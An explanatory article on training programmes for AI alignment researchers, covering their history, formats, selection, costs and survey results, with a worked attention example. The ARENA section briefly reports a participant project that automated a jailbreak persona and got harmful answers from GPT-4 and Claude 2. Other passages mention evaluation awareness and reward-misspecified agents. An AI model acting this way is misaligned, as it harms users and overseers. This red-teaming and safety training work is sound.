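# Training programmes for AI alignment researchers: what they offer, how they select, and whom they reach

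## What the training programmes are and how they began

Training programmes for AI alignment researchers are courses, bootcamps and fellowships that prepare newcomers for research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. They mainly serve people outside the established AI laboratories. They award no degrees, almost none charge tuition, and the most selective pay a stipend. Several now also cover security and governance, which are part of the wider field of AI safety.

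Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 that an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Under this definition, alignment depends on what a system is trying to do, not on how capable it is. Richard Ngo, who wrote the curriculum for one of the earliest courses on the subject, includes Christiano's definition for discussion and distinguishes two ways training can go wrong. In reward misspecification, the score that developers use to train a system fails to capture what they want. For example, an agent that earns points in a boat race may circle through the bonus targets and never finish. In goal misgeneralisation, the score is right, but the system learns a different goal that earned the same score during training. If the coin is at the far right of every practice level of a game, an agent may learn simply to run right, and the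 error becomes visible only when the coin is somewhere else. According to Ngo, this can happen because a system does not use the reward function while it acts, so the motive it learned need only have coincided with reward during training.

Some researchers study such problems mathematically, but most run experiments on transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, gives one person's estimate that these experimenters make up more than 80% of full-time AI safety researchers. According to the guide, a junior experimenter needs both engineering and research ability. Engineering ability includes writing code that works, running experiments, and setting up the computing infrastructure for them. Research ability includes understanding papers,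 finding questions worth asking, designing experiments that answer them, and noticing where the results contradict each other. Newcomers tend to have only one of these abilities. A physicist or mathematician may have years of research experience but little experience writing code, while a software engineer may never have had to choose a research question.

MATS, a full-time research fellowship, uses a slightly different list when it selects and develops people: depth in one specialism, breadth across the field, and "taste", meaning good judgement about which first step to take, which assumptions to question and when to abandon a line of work. Taste is harder to teach through exercises than engineering is, which helps to explain why the field has both bootcamps and mentored fellowships.

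### Why universities supplied few such people

Around 2020, many universities taught machine learning, but few taught alignment. *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* (2022), which introduced a summer course for undergraduates, said the organisers did not think any university devoted multiple weeks to AI safety. It cited no survey, but the course's syllabus fits this impression. The organisers could use public lectures from MIT, the University of Michigan and New York University for the machine-learning weeks, but Dan Hendrycks, then at UC Berkeley, produced new ones for the safety weeks.

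In Cambridge, England, for example, the only regular activity for people interested in AI safety in November 2020 was a group that read and discussed a paper or blog post, according to EA Cambridge. EA Cambridge is the local branch of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Nobody had settled whether members of the group needed to know machine learning, regulars had large, random gaps in their knowledge, and keen newcomers stopped coming. Other people spent months or years reading blog posts alone to work out who was doing what. The organiser compared the situation to a physicist urging everyone to contribute to quantum physics in a world without physics degrees.

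People who could find a supervisor could do a doctorate, but the proposal for *AI Safety Research Camp* argued that this was a slow and expensive way to find out whether research suited them. It suggested a short camp as a cheaper trial, though not as a full replacement for a degree.

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) went further in 2022. Its organisers believed that many potential alignment researchers already existed but were held back by ordinary obstacles: they had no contacts to help them find a mentor, no peers to discuss research with, too little money, or too little appetite for risk. If the organisers were right, a stipend, a desk and an introduction can turn able people into researchers who would otherwise have done something else; if not, the programmes mostly select people who would have entered the field anyway.

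### Courses, bootcamps, fellowships and the ladder between them

The programmes fall into three types. Introductory courses teach basic knowledge, usually remotely, and require little or no original research. Bootcamps offer intensive practice in machine-learning engineering, usually in person and for about a week to a month. In fellowships, participants do research under a mentor for several months, and the full-time ones are usually paid. A programme's name is a poor guide to its type. ML Safety Scholars was a course, and AI Safety Camp is now a part-time online fellowship.

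According to the roadmap, a programme gives aspiring researchers skills, career capital and contacts. Career capital means evidence that persuades the next selector, and most of it comes from written output. A forum post or preprint helps, a paper at a machine-learning conference helps more, and a first-author paper in the main proceedings of a leading conference helps most. Simply listing the programme on a CV helps much less. Contacts depend on the format, since an online fellow mostly meets one mentor and a few teammates, while a fellow in a shared office can also talk to everyone else's mentors. Because people need career capital to get into the more selective programmes as well as jobs, each programme both trains and certifies its participants, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the training or the certification helped them.

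The guide arranges the programmes as a ladder with four levels:

1. **Introductory course.** The author names two from BlueDot Impact, a London-linked nonprofit: a five-day course on AGI strategy (AGI being artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities) and a six-day one on technical safety.
2. **Bootcamp and other practice.** ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is the main entry, and many fellowship mentors assume its material. ML4Good's shorter bootcamps, weekend hackathons and brief supervised projects also belong here.
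3. **Part-time, unpaid, online fellowship.** SPAR is the author's default; AI Safety Camp, MARS, the Apart Fellowship and Algoverse's safety fellowship are the alternatives. The aim is a first strong research result, and the author expects most people to need several rounds, which they can fit around a job.
4. **Full-time, paid, in-person fellowship.** MATS belongs here, as do the fellowships of two frontier laboratories (companies that train the most capable models), Anthropic and OpenAI. The author regards these as research jobs in all but name.

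The author estimates that the whole move into the field takes several months if all goes well, and a year or more in the median case.

This is one person's scheme, and no body administers it, but the organisations describe the steps before and after their own in much the same way. ARENA advertises that its alumni have gone on to MATS and to two London fellowships, LASR Labs and Pivotal. ML4Good looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course. On its *Technical AI Safety* page, BlueDot Impact says that it runs "a talent pipeline, not just a course". A talent pipeline is the sequence of steps from hearing of a field to working in it. Naci Cankaya, now at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did research on AI hardware first at SPAR and then at MATS, as the guide would recommend.

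Many people skip steps. The roadmap's author advises machine-learning researchers with several publications to apply only to the top fellowships or directly for jobs. MATS also welcomes technical researchers with no machine-learning experience if they show strong reasoning and research potential. But the roadmap's author has the impression, based on anecdotes, that the median person admitted to a full-time fellowship has a first-author paper at a leading conference or something equivalent. Both can be true, because most of the people a programme admits may exceed its minimum requirements.

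### From a hostel in Gran Canaria to MATS

AI Safety Camp is the oldest of these programmes. In November 2017 Linda Linsefors went to an effective altruism conference in London hoping to find people to do safety research with, and left with a rough plan to rent a venue and invite them. A few volunteers joined her. According to AI Safety Camp, they planned a small pilot in Gran Canaria in April 2018 and a full camp in July, but they received more good applications than their 12-person flat had beds, so they booked a hostel and held the full camp in April. AI Safety Camp's summary sheet, *AISC 1*, lists 20 participants in five teams, at a cost of €579 each.

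The teams prepared online for about six weeks and then worked together for ten days. There were no teachers. Participants proposed the topics and wrote for advice to senior researchers, many of whom replied slowly. The organisers had expected experts' time to be scarce, since one of their aims was to use it efficiently. Within about a month of the camp, Christiano had funded one team to continue, and at least two participants had changed their career plans towards AI safety. Most of the organisers were exhausted, and former participants took over the next camp, in Prague that October. After the ninth edition, which had 150 participants, AI Safety Camp announced that it had run out of money, but it survived and took applications for new teams in November 2026.

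The Cambridge discussion group led to a different kind of programme, based on a structured curriculum that Ngo offered to write. From January to March 2021, ten leaders of local AI safety groups tried it out in two groups of five, one led by Ngo and the other by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. The programme became AGI Safety Fundamentals. For the summer round, EA Cambridge expected about 50 applicants, received more than 250, and admitted 168, with 28 facilitators to lead the discussions. Pandemic lockdowns may have increased demand for anything online. The same team later set up BlueDot Impact, whose *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* announced the first round under the new name, for February to April 2023.

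Soon after its summer round ended, the course began supplying participants to a research programme. In autumn 2021 SERI asked the course's facilitators to name promising participants, interviewed those named, and paid the ones it chose for a six-week trial at ten hours a week. Hubinger was the only mentor. Each participant wrote a clearer, expanded version of an existing piece of alignment research, and Hubinger used the results to decide who would go on to two months of original research. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $195,000 in grants for the programme. By the summer of 2022 the programme had six mentors and brought its scholars to Berkeley, California.

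The programme's changing name has caused some confusion. "SERI" stood for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and "MATS" for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, where "theory" meant reasoning about alignment from first principles instead of running experiments. The programme soon included experiments too, and the full name became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. The spring 2023 call still used the name SERI MATS, although the programme was by then a joint project with the separate Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Later that year the organisers were writing "MATS, formerly SERI MATS". The programme now belongs to an independent charity, MATS Research, which calls its participants fellows.

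Two programmes in 2022 tried to close the engineering gap. Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure, two nonprofits in Berkeley, announced the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, or MLAB, for 3 to 22 January, with travel, housing and food paid. They planned for about 20 people, but 28 came, and Redwood Research planned a second run for about 40 people in August. ML Safety Scholars, which ran remotely from 20 June to 19 August, accepted undergraduates with no knowledge of machine learning and paid them $4,500 for finishing. The Center for AI Safety's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports 63 graduates.

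### Growth to the end of 2026

MATS had 60 scholars and 15 mentors in the summer of 2023. When it invited applications for summer 2026, it counted 446 fellows over four years; by September 2026 the figure on its home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, was 631. Part of the increase comes from an autumn cohort (the group admitted to one run of a programme) that MATS added in 2026, bringing it to three cohorts a year. MATS has also expanded into governance, biosecurity and the founding of new organisations, so its later totals include people who are not alignment researchers. BlueDot says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 across all its courses, which take far less time per person than MATS.

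Universities have begun to offer some training. In spring 2026, MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) offered an eight-week introductory reading group with trained assistants and no work outside the weekly meeting. Frontier laboratories now recruit through their own fellowships, including OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, announced in April 2026.

The main programmes running or recruiting in late 2026 offered these terms:

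| Programme | Type | Length | Place | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, Technical AI Safety | Introductory course | 30 hours, over 6 days or 6 weeks | Online | None; free to attend |
| ML4Good | Bootcamp | 9 days (technical track) | UK and France | None; participants pay for travel |
| ARENA | Bootcamp | 4–5 weeks | London | None; travel, housing and meals covered |
| SPAR | Part-time fellowship | About 3 months | Online | None, according to the roadmap's author |
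| AI Safety Camp | Part-time fellowship | About 3 months | Online | None, according to the roadmap's author |
| Pivotal | Full-time fellowship | 9 weeks | London | "Fully-funded" |
| LASR Labs | Full-time fellowship | 13 weeks | London | £11,000, plus food and travel |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | Full-time fellowship | 10 weeks | Berkeley and London | $5,000 a month |
| MATS, winter 2027 | Full-time fellowship | 12 weeks | Berkeley and London | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel |

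The Pivotal terms come from Pivotal Research's event page, *Inside Pivotal*. MATS's home page gives a third figure for its stipend, $1,250 a week, or about $5,400 a month. That equals the $15,000 it paid for 12 weeks in summer 2026, so MATS has probably not updated the page to the newer rate. Pay is rising at LASR Labs too, if cleverhack's directory, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), correctly lists £15,000 for the next round.

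The same directory lists two more full-time fellowships, ERA and Astra. ERA runs for ten weeks in Cambridge, while Astra runs for five months in Berkeley and pays $8,400 a month. The directory also lists the MATS Residency, which is a step above the roadmap's fourth level. The residency takes up to 30 researchers a year for between six months and two years to pursue their own research agendas, on salaries of $155,000 to $285,000.

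## ML Safety Scholars and other introductory courses

The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit Dan Hendrycks directs, announced ML Safety Scholars only a few weeks after the course's organisers saw the need for it. Applications closed about three weeks before teaching began, by which time many students had made other summer plans. More than 450 people still applied, and the Center admitted just over 100.

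All the teaching material would have been available without the programme, including Hendrycks's new safety lectures, which the Center would have released anyway. Thomas Woodside, who managed the programme and wrote its retrospective, therefore judged it against studying the same lectures alone. Beyond the lectures, the programme could give students deadlines, help when they got stuck, each other's company, a credential and a stipend.

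Undergraduates and school-leavers about to start a degree could apply. Applicants needed differential calculus, some linear algebra or statistics, and enough programming to learn Python on their own. Many already knew some machine learning. Of those who graduated, 48% had taken an online course in it and 26% had used it in a job. Even more already knew about AI safety. Two thirds had read a book on it, 29% had finished AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group, and 90% had had some contact with AI safety or effective altruism. The Center had advertised on the forums and in the local groups where such people gather, so the course mostly taught skills to people who were already interested. Anyone could take the course from home, but most graduates came from a few countries. Of the 63 graduates, 32 came from the United States and another 18 from Britain, Canada, Australia or Ireland.

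### Ten weeks of study

The first two weeks covered older, simpler machine learning methods, such as logistic regression. They also covered gradient descent, which adjusts a model step by step to reduce its error. Over the next three weeks, students worked through deep learning, including backpropagation (the calculation that works out how each part of a neural network should change), networks for images and for text, and an overview of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

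Weeks six to eight covered Hendrycks's safety course. It began with risk-management models of how accidents happen, then turned to robustness (keeping a system reliable when its inputs are unusual or hostile), monitoring (noticing hazards such as unexpected abilities), alignment, and the debate over whether AI could threaten human survival. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* says the Center left out research areas with no experimental machine-learning component. The organisers planned a final project for the ninth week and later added a tenth week for it. Students could skip the project and receive $500 less than the full $4,500.

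The organisers expected each week to cover about three weeks of ordinary university lectures and to take 30 to 40 hours. Programming assignments made up much of the work, because students may think they understand a method until they have to implement it. Students also read essays on AI risk and could attend talks by researchers, which usually drew 15 to 20 people. Partway through, Hendrycks suggested adding research papers. For each paper, students wrote a summary and named a non-obvious strength and a non-obvious weakness. Many praised this exercise unprompted, and one described it as "roleplaying as a researcher".

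Each teaching assistant held two office hours a week. There were sixteen hours in total, which implies about eight assistants for just over 100 students. The hours were spread across time zones, though most fell in the American daytime. The assistants also marked every assignment, answered written questions and followed up on missing work. The pass mark was usually 70%, and students who failed could resubmit. Woodside at first required students to pass every assignment but later let them miss two. He spent at least 30 hours a week on administration while the course ran.

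### Completion, ratings and faults

Sixty-three participants graduated from ML Safety Scholars and 41 dropped out, a completion rate of 61%. Under the original rule on assignments, about six of the graduates would probably not have finished in time, and the rate would have been nearer 55%. About 71% of participants in the summer 2021 round of AGI Safety Fundamentals attended at least three quarters of its discussions, but that course took only three or four hours a week. ML Safety Scholars was close to a full-time job, so its dropout rate is not surprising.

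Dropouts could give more than one reason. Thirteen cited personal, family or health problems, twelve wanted to spend the time on other things, and eight found the material harder or slower than expected. Applicants had confirmed they could spare 30 to 40 hours a week, but many told Woodside they had thought this was an exaggeration. They were partly right, since only 47% of graduates reported spending more than 30 hours a week, although 78% reported more than 20.

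Another eight students left because of plagiarism, and the organisers suspected 19 in all, or nearly one in five. At least two seem to have enrolled only to collect the stipend by copying, and the organisers expelled them without pay. More often, the students who copied were struggling with the work. Woodside partly blames the course's own rules. It had no detailed plagiarism policy at the start, and it at first granted extensions only for reasons such as illness, so students who had simply fallen behind had to request an unofficial exception, drop out, or cheat.

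Women's odds of dropping out were 5.5 times those of men (80% confidence interval 2.6 to 12), so the direction of the gap is fairly clear but its size is very uncertain. Women cited other commitments or personal and health reasons more often than men did, and the organisers detected plagiarism among them more often. Woodside thinks offering extensions openly and following up sooner with people who fell behind would have kept more of them.

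Students who finished the course were pleased with it. All of them answered an anonymous survey, which was required for the last part of the stipend, and 62% rated the deep-learning weeks "very useful". Most said they would not have taken part without the stipend, and five said money was their main motive. Many were trying to work in AI safety and felt surer of that choice after the course. Some wanted to do safety research less than before, which Woodside does not count as a failure because many had come to test whether it suited them. First- and second-year undergraduates were the most likely to conclude they were a good fit, and students in the United States were less likely to do so than those elsewhere. Dropouts did not take this survey, so the results cover only students for whom the course worked well enough that they finished it.

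In the survey, 44 of the 63 graduates said they had come to think AI safety a more important problem, and one said less important. This could mean that people take the problem more seriously once they understand it, or that the graduates had read mostly one side of the argument. Woodside would now include more counterarguments. In *Thread: Reflections on the AGI Safety Fundamentals course?*, a participant in AGI Safety Fundamentals also wanted more counterarguments in that course.

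The students mostly did well in a final exam, but the exam cannot show how much of the material they already knew before the course. Among graduates, neither an earlier online course in machine learning nor advanced mathematics predicted grades. The teaching may have evened out these differences, although with 63 people a statistical test would detect only a large effect.

Woodside also found fault with the timetable. The early machine-learning weeks were the least useful, and the deep-learning weeks went too fast. Students fell behind and had about two weeks for safety instead of three. Each week's work was due a full week after that week ended, so procrastinators did not open the week-five lectures until week six. Some students could not program well enough, which the application form should have caught. The weekly discussions did not have a leader for each small group, and some students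 were in video calls where nobody else had their camera on.

### Cost and successors

The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded the programme. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead et al., 2022) lists a grant of up to $490,000 for up to 100 students, or at most about $7,800 per graduate. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, a modelling exercise that the Center published in July 2023, gives a lower budget of $330,000, or about $5,200 per graduate and $3,200 per student admitted. This figure is not from accounts, but it looks plausible, because full stipends for the 63 graduates would come to $283,500, which is most of the budget.

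Woodside promised another survey for spring 2023 to find out what the students had gone on to do. The Center does not appear to have published one, so nobody outside it can say how many of the 63 became safety researchers. Its July 2023 model instead used surveys of practitioners and the judgement of its own staff.

The programme never ran again. By September 2022 the Center was already recruiting for an abridged version, Introduction to ML Safety, which lasted eight weeks at about five hours a week. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program*, applicants now had to know deep learning before they started. Each discussion group had a facilitator, who was paid about $30 an hour. This addressed one of the summer programme's most obvious faults. The stipend fell to $1,000 and, for legal and practical reasons, was limited to people eligible to work in the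 United States. FTX collapsed that November, so the original funder could not have paid for a second summer anyway.

Two rounds of the shorter course in 2023 reached about 100 people, according to the Center for AI Safety (2023). The Center then built a broader course around a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which had 240 participants, according to the Center for AI Safety (2024). The *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* that began in November 2025 again required about five hours a week, with an opening week on the fundamentals of AI, seven weeks on the main material and four weeks for projects.

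None of these taught machine learning to beginners. When a reader asked in 2023 for an equivalent to ML Safety Scholars, one of its organisers recommended a free online course in machine learning followed by Introduction to ML Safety. Beginners who followed this advice would again be studying alone, which the 2022 programme had set out to improve on.

### Courses built on discussion

AGI Safety Fundamentals was a reading and discussion course that had never tried to teach engineering. In 2021 it ran for seven weeks. Each week, participants read for about two hours and then met for an hour and a half in groups of about five, each with a facilitator. According to *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, the organisers grouped people with similar backgrounds, so that a machine-learning student and a philosopher, for example, could have separate discussions. An optional project of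 about ten hours followed.

Discussion courses were cheap per student and could admit most applicants. For the 2022 round, BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports 450 applications, 342 offers and a cost of roughly £440 per student. That was perhaps a sixth of what ML Safety Scholars spent on each person it admitted, but for something like a tenth of the study time, so an hour of study was not obviously cheaper. A discussion course could, however, offer a little teaching to many more people.

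BlueDot Impact has kept the same design but runs its courses over a shorter period. In its 2026 courses, around eight people and a facilitator meet on Zoom for two hours, after two or three hours of reading and writing. Participants choose between daily and weekly sessions. Most people start with *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour course on where AI is heading and what might be done about it. The technical course then surveys the main lines of safety research, including interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluations of what models can and will do, and AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. BlueDot asks only for a basic grasp of how language models learn, and offers a two-hour introduction to people who lack it. It also runs a 40-hour course called *Frontier AI Governance* and a course on biosecurity.

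BlueDot Impact uses software for much of its course administration. Participants who miss a session, for example, can switch to another group without staff help. Such tools let BlueDot start a course every month instead of every four or five months, with the same number of staff. BlueDot has estimated that more than 100 local groups teach from its curricula, and *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses* (Landes, 2026) confirms that anyone may do so without asking.

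University groups were early adopters, and some changed the format. *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* describes how the student groups at Harvard and MIT ran eight two-hour meetings and did all the reading in the room. This meant nobody could arrive unprepared, but it left less time for discussion than an online group would have had. The organisers said that good facilitators, a high bar for admission, smooth organisation and even printed readings also seemed to matter at Harvard. They did not know whether reading together would work over video.

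The spring 2026 group at MIT AI Alignment began with capability trends and the two kinds of training failure, then covered control, interpretability, liability law and American chip export controls, and ended with careers. The organisers also took applications for a virtual summer course. A later version of MIT AI Alignment's curriculum adds evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. Organisers can add such a topic to a reading list within months, which is faster than a textbook can be revised.

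### What these formats can teach

| Course | Needed at the start | Study time | Teaching | Work produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars, 2022 | Calculus, programming | 30–40 hours a week for 9–10 weeks | Lectures, office hours | Marked code, paper reviews, optional project |
| Introduction to ML Safety, autumn 2022 | Deep learning | 5 hours a week for 8 weeks | Lectures, led discussion | Written assignments |
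| BlueDot, Technical AI Safety, 2026 | Basics of language models | 30 hours | Led discussion | Short written exercises |
| BlueDot, Project Sprint, 2026 | Programming | 30 hours | Weekly mentoring | A small research or engineering project |
| MIT reading group, spring 2026 | Optional self-paced introduction | 8 weekly meetings | Led discussion | None |

Material with known answers suits remote teaching, because an assistant who has never met the student can check whether a neural network trains and mark the code. This takes staff time, which rises with every student and assignment, and enough of the student's own time that ML Safety Scholars needed stipends. Discussion courses avoid most of this work by leaving out the engineering. Their participants can learn what the open problems are, who is working on them and where the main arguments are weak, but the courses do not test whether participants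 could run an experiment.

Even discussion groups need facilitators. The Center's groups did badly without them, while participants in AGI Safety Fundamentals valued facilitators who could clear up confusions on the spot. In 2021 most participants got little from the written exercises or skipped them, because facilitators never brought them up in discussion.

Research judgement is much harder to fit into an introductory course, because it develops when someone picks a question, finds out that it was a poor one and picks again, with a more experienced person watching closely enough to explain what was wrong with it. ML Safety Scholars left projects to the last two weeks, and some students gave theirs up because they were behind or term had begun. Many who tried the ten-hour project in AGI Safety Fundamentals wanted more time or more help from experts. BlueDot Impact described the project phase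 of its February 2023 alignment course as "totally unstructured and not helpful".

BlueDot Impact now runs a separate Technical AI Safety Project Sprint, which it says gives participants 30 hours to make their own contribution, with weekly advice from an expert. This is the closest feedback any of these courses offers, and participants can come away with a first piece of work to show a fellowship. But 30 hours is less than one working week, so a participant who chooses a bad question has little time to recover. After the much longer ML Safety Scholars programme in summer 2022, one graduate was "still fairly unsure how good a fit I am" for technical safety research, though they noted that resolving this had not been an explicit goal.

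## MLAB and later engineering bootcamps

MLAB, Redwood Research's bootcamp, had participants program together in one room for about eight hours a day, with teachers on hand, whereas ML Safety Scholars set its programming assignments as homework. MLAB taught engineering and covered much less of the debate about AI risk than the introductory courses did.

Buck Shlegeris, who worked at Redwood, and Ned Ruggeri designed the curriculum. Ruggeri had co-founded App Academy, a commercial coding school that Shlegeris had once attended. Habryka and Buck (2021), in *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, promised three weeks of teaching by engineers from alignment organisations. ("Buck" is Shlegeris's name on the forum.) The organisers paid for travel, housing and food, and lent each participant a desktop computer with the software already installed. The classes took place at Constellation,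 a shared office where staff of Open Philanthropy and several alignment groups also worked, so participants met possible employers at lunch.

The January 2022 run was open to students, young professionals and people already working on alignment who wanted to brush up their machine learning. For the August run, the organisers asked for strong programmers with about a year of university-level applied mathematics (Buck and Nadeau, 2022, *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*). Applicants filled in a form, took online tests and then talked to an organiser. People who did not plan to work in effective altruism could apply, but the selection strongly favoured those who did. Redwood also hired teaching assistants, who had to know the material already or have a free month to learn it.

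Redwood reported that the January participants rated the bootcamp highly. In the final survey, many said it was more useful than they had expected and that they were surprised by how much they enjoyed building things. Redwood hired three participants and three teaching assistants, and made an offer to a fourth participant, who took another job. About two thirds of the 28 participants were students who could not start work immediately, which leaves nine or ten who could. If the offers went to people in that group, Redwood tried to hire nearly half of them. That is a good result for an employer, but it doesn't show how much people learned in the three weeks and how much they already knew.

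### Learning by rebuilding

Participants worked in pairs, five or six days a week, with a daily lecture and some reading. In pair programming, two people share one problem, and usually one types while the other checks and asks questions. The exercises started with small components and built up to whole language models:

1. **Array programming.** Before the course, participants practised calculating with whole tables of numbers at once. They then used PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, to write a renderer, a program that draws a picture of a scene. This needs the same operations as a neural network, and mistakes are visible in the picture.
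2. **An image network.** They rebuilt ResNet, a well-known image classifier, layer by layer, and loaded the weights (the numbers a network learns) from a trained copy. If every layer is right, the rebuilt network classifies images as well as the original.
3. **Training.** They wrote the algorithms that adjust the weights, and a simple clone of part of PyTorch, including backpropagation.
4. **Transformers.** In the second week they rebuilt two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, gave them further training on new text, and tried out interpretability methods on GPT-2.
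5. **Scale and reinforcement learning.** The third week covered ways to split a model across several processors, reinforcement learning, and more interpretability. A fourth week of projects was optional.

Shlegeris preferred small exercises to reading papers or reproducing them whole because learners find out sooner whether they are right. Someone who reproduces a whole paper and gets the wrong result may not know which of twenty parts is broken. The organisers did not expect everyone to finish, and preferred that participants cover less material and understand it well.

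ARENA, which grew out of MLAB, supplies unit tests with its exercises. Each test runs the learner's code on an input with a known answer and checks whether the output matches that answer.

### Attention for three tokens

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. GPT-2 uses at least 768 numbers per token, but two are enough to show the method. In this example, three tokens have the lists (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

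An attention head, one unit of this mechanism, multiplies each list by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. A token's query and the other tokens' keys together determine how much it takes from each of them, and the values are what it takes. In this example, the matrices turn a token (a, b) into the query (a + b, 0), the key (a, b) and the value (10a, 10b). The learner then calculates the output for the third token:

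1. Its query is (2, 0). The three keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).
2. Multiply the query by each key, number by number, and add up. The scores are 2, 0 and 2.
3. Divide by the square root of the query's length, √2, so that scores do not grow just because queries are longer. This gives 1.414, 0 and 1.414.
4. Block any tokens that come later in the text. The third token is the last, so nothing changes here.
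5. Apply the softmax function, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Raising *e* to each score gives 4.113, 1 and 4.113. Dividing by their total, 9.226, gives 0.446, 0.108 and 0.446.
6. Multiply the values (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10) by these weights and add them up. The output is (8.9, 5.5).

The same steps give the other two rows:

| Token | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 | Output |
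|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (10, 0) |
| 2 | 0.670 | 0.330 | 0 | (6.7, 3.3) |
| 3 | 0.446 | 0.108 | 0.446 | (8.9, 5.5) |

For the whole text at once, the formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. The blocking happens just before the softmax. A full head also has a fourth matrix, which converts the result before it is added back to the token's list.

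The code takes only a few lines, but it is easy to get wrong without noticing. If the learner applies the softmax down the columns of the score table instead of along the rows, the program still runs because the table of weights has the same shape. The first token's output changes from (10, 0) to about (2.5, 0), and a unit test catches the error. If the learner forgets to block later tokens, the first token's output becomes about (8.0, 6.0) because it includes information from later words. A model trained to predict the next word could then copy the answer, so its training results would look excellent but it would fail when it had to write its own text.

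The exercise also prepares people for interpretability. Transformer Circuits, a site for interpretability research, offers a harder version in which learners choose a head's matrices by hand to make it do a particular job. One task is to build an induction head, which helps a model continue a sequence it has already seen. If "B" followed "A" earlier in the text and "A" comes up again, the model should make "B" more likely. This can be built with two heads. The first gives each token a record of the token before it, so "B" carries a record of "A". The second finds the record that matches the current token, "A", and attends to the token carrying it, "B". Building this teaches learners that the query and key matrices determine where a head attends, while the value and output matrices determine what it moves. ARENA's participants look for the same mechanism in trained models.

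### From MLAB to ARENA

ARENA's second run took place from 22 May to 30 June 2023 in the London office of MATS. *ARENA 2.0* (McDougall and O'Rourke, 2023) describes a curriculum that drew on MLAB's, a deep-learning curriculum by the researcher Jacob Hilton, and feedback from the first run. Participants were to spend at least 240 hours on it, or six 40-hour weeks. The four taught chapters were prerequisites (5 days), transformers and interpretability (8 days), reinforcement learning (7 days) and training at scale (4 days). Participants then did a final capstone project of their own choosing.

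About 16 people answered the final survey. All agreed that they had gained practical skills they would need in their ideal job, and 12 were more confident that they suited the field. They rated how well the material was structured on a ten-point scale, and the median score was 9 for transformers and interpretability, 6 for reinforcement learning and 5 for training at scale. McDougall and O'Rourke thought they had tested the weaker chapters on too few people. Some participants also complained that ready-made libraries hid the details they had come to learn, which supports Shlegeris's case for building from scratch. The organisers moved the most important parts of training at scale into other chapters and replaced it with a week on evaluations, in which participants design and build their own.

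Some projects were real research. One group studied goal misgeneralisation in a network trained to solve mazes. Another automated a way to get language models to adopt a persona that ignores their safeguards, and obtained harmful answers from GPT-4 and Claude 2.

ARENA has since surveyed participants before and after each run. The table gives their average ratings of their own skill, out of ten, from the reports on ARENA 6.0, ARENA 7.0 and ARENA 8.0:

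| | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Sept–Oct 2025 | Jan–Feb 2026 | May–June 2026 |
| Applications | about 280 | about 370 | 571 |
| Participants | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Interpretability, before and after | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, before and after | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| Evaluations, before and after | 4.2 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
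| Estimated weeks to learn the material alone | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| Enjoyment | 8.9 | 9.7 | 8.8 |

These gains are large and similar from run to run, but they measure participants' confidence rather than their skill. Some participants in 2025 pointed out that they had known too little at the start to judge their own skill, so their first ratings were too high and the survey understated their progress. ARENA now asks participants at the end how accurate their first rating was. In the summer of 2026, most thought it had been about right, a sizeable minority thought it had been too low, and two thought it had been too high. These answers make a serious bias in either direction less likely, though participants could still have misjudged their skill both at the start and at the end.

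Ratings on specific tasks are more convincing, because people who have just built something know whether it worked. Average confidence rose from 6.6 to 9.2 for building a simple transformer from scratch, and from 2.9 to 7.6 for building an agent with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. McDougall and O'Rourke wrote in 2023 that they wanted measures, such as graded projects, that didn't rely on self-reports. Three years later, ARENA's reports still rely on surveys, although the course already has unit tests and could easily add a short coding task at the start and end.

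About ten of the 26 participants in summer 2026 criticised the morning lectures, mostly for going too fast, though a similar number praised them. Some participants said they and others had got through only about half of the material in the interpretability week.

ARENA's ninth run, from 5 October to 6 November 2026, had around 30 places. ARENA asked participants to do about eight hours of preparation, and let those who already knew the basics of neural networks skip the first week. The following weeks covered transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, and evaluations, and the final week was for reproducing or extending a research paper. The material now includes AI control and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them.

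### Why the format outlived Redwood's bootcamp

Redwood Research ran MLAB twice and has no plans to run it again, but has not said why. Redwood is a research organisation, and teaching 40 people probably took engineers away from their own projects. ARENA, by contrast, was set up to teach and has its own funding from Coefficient Giving.

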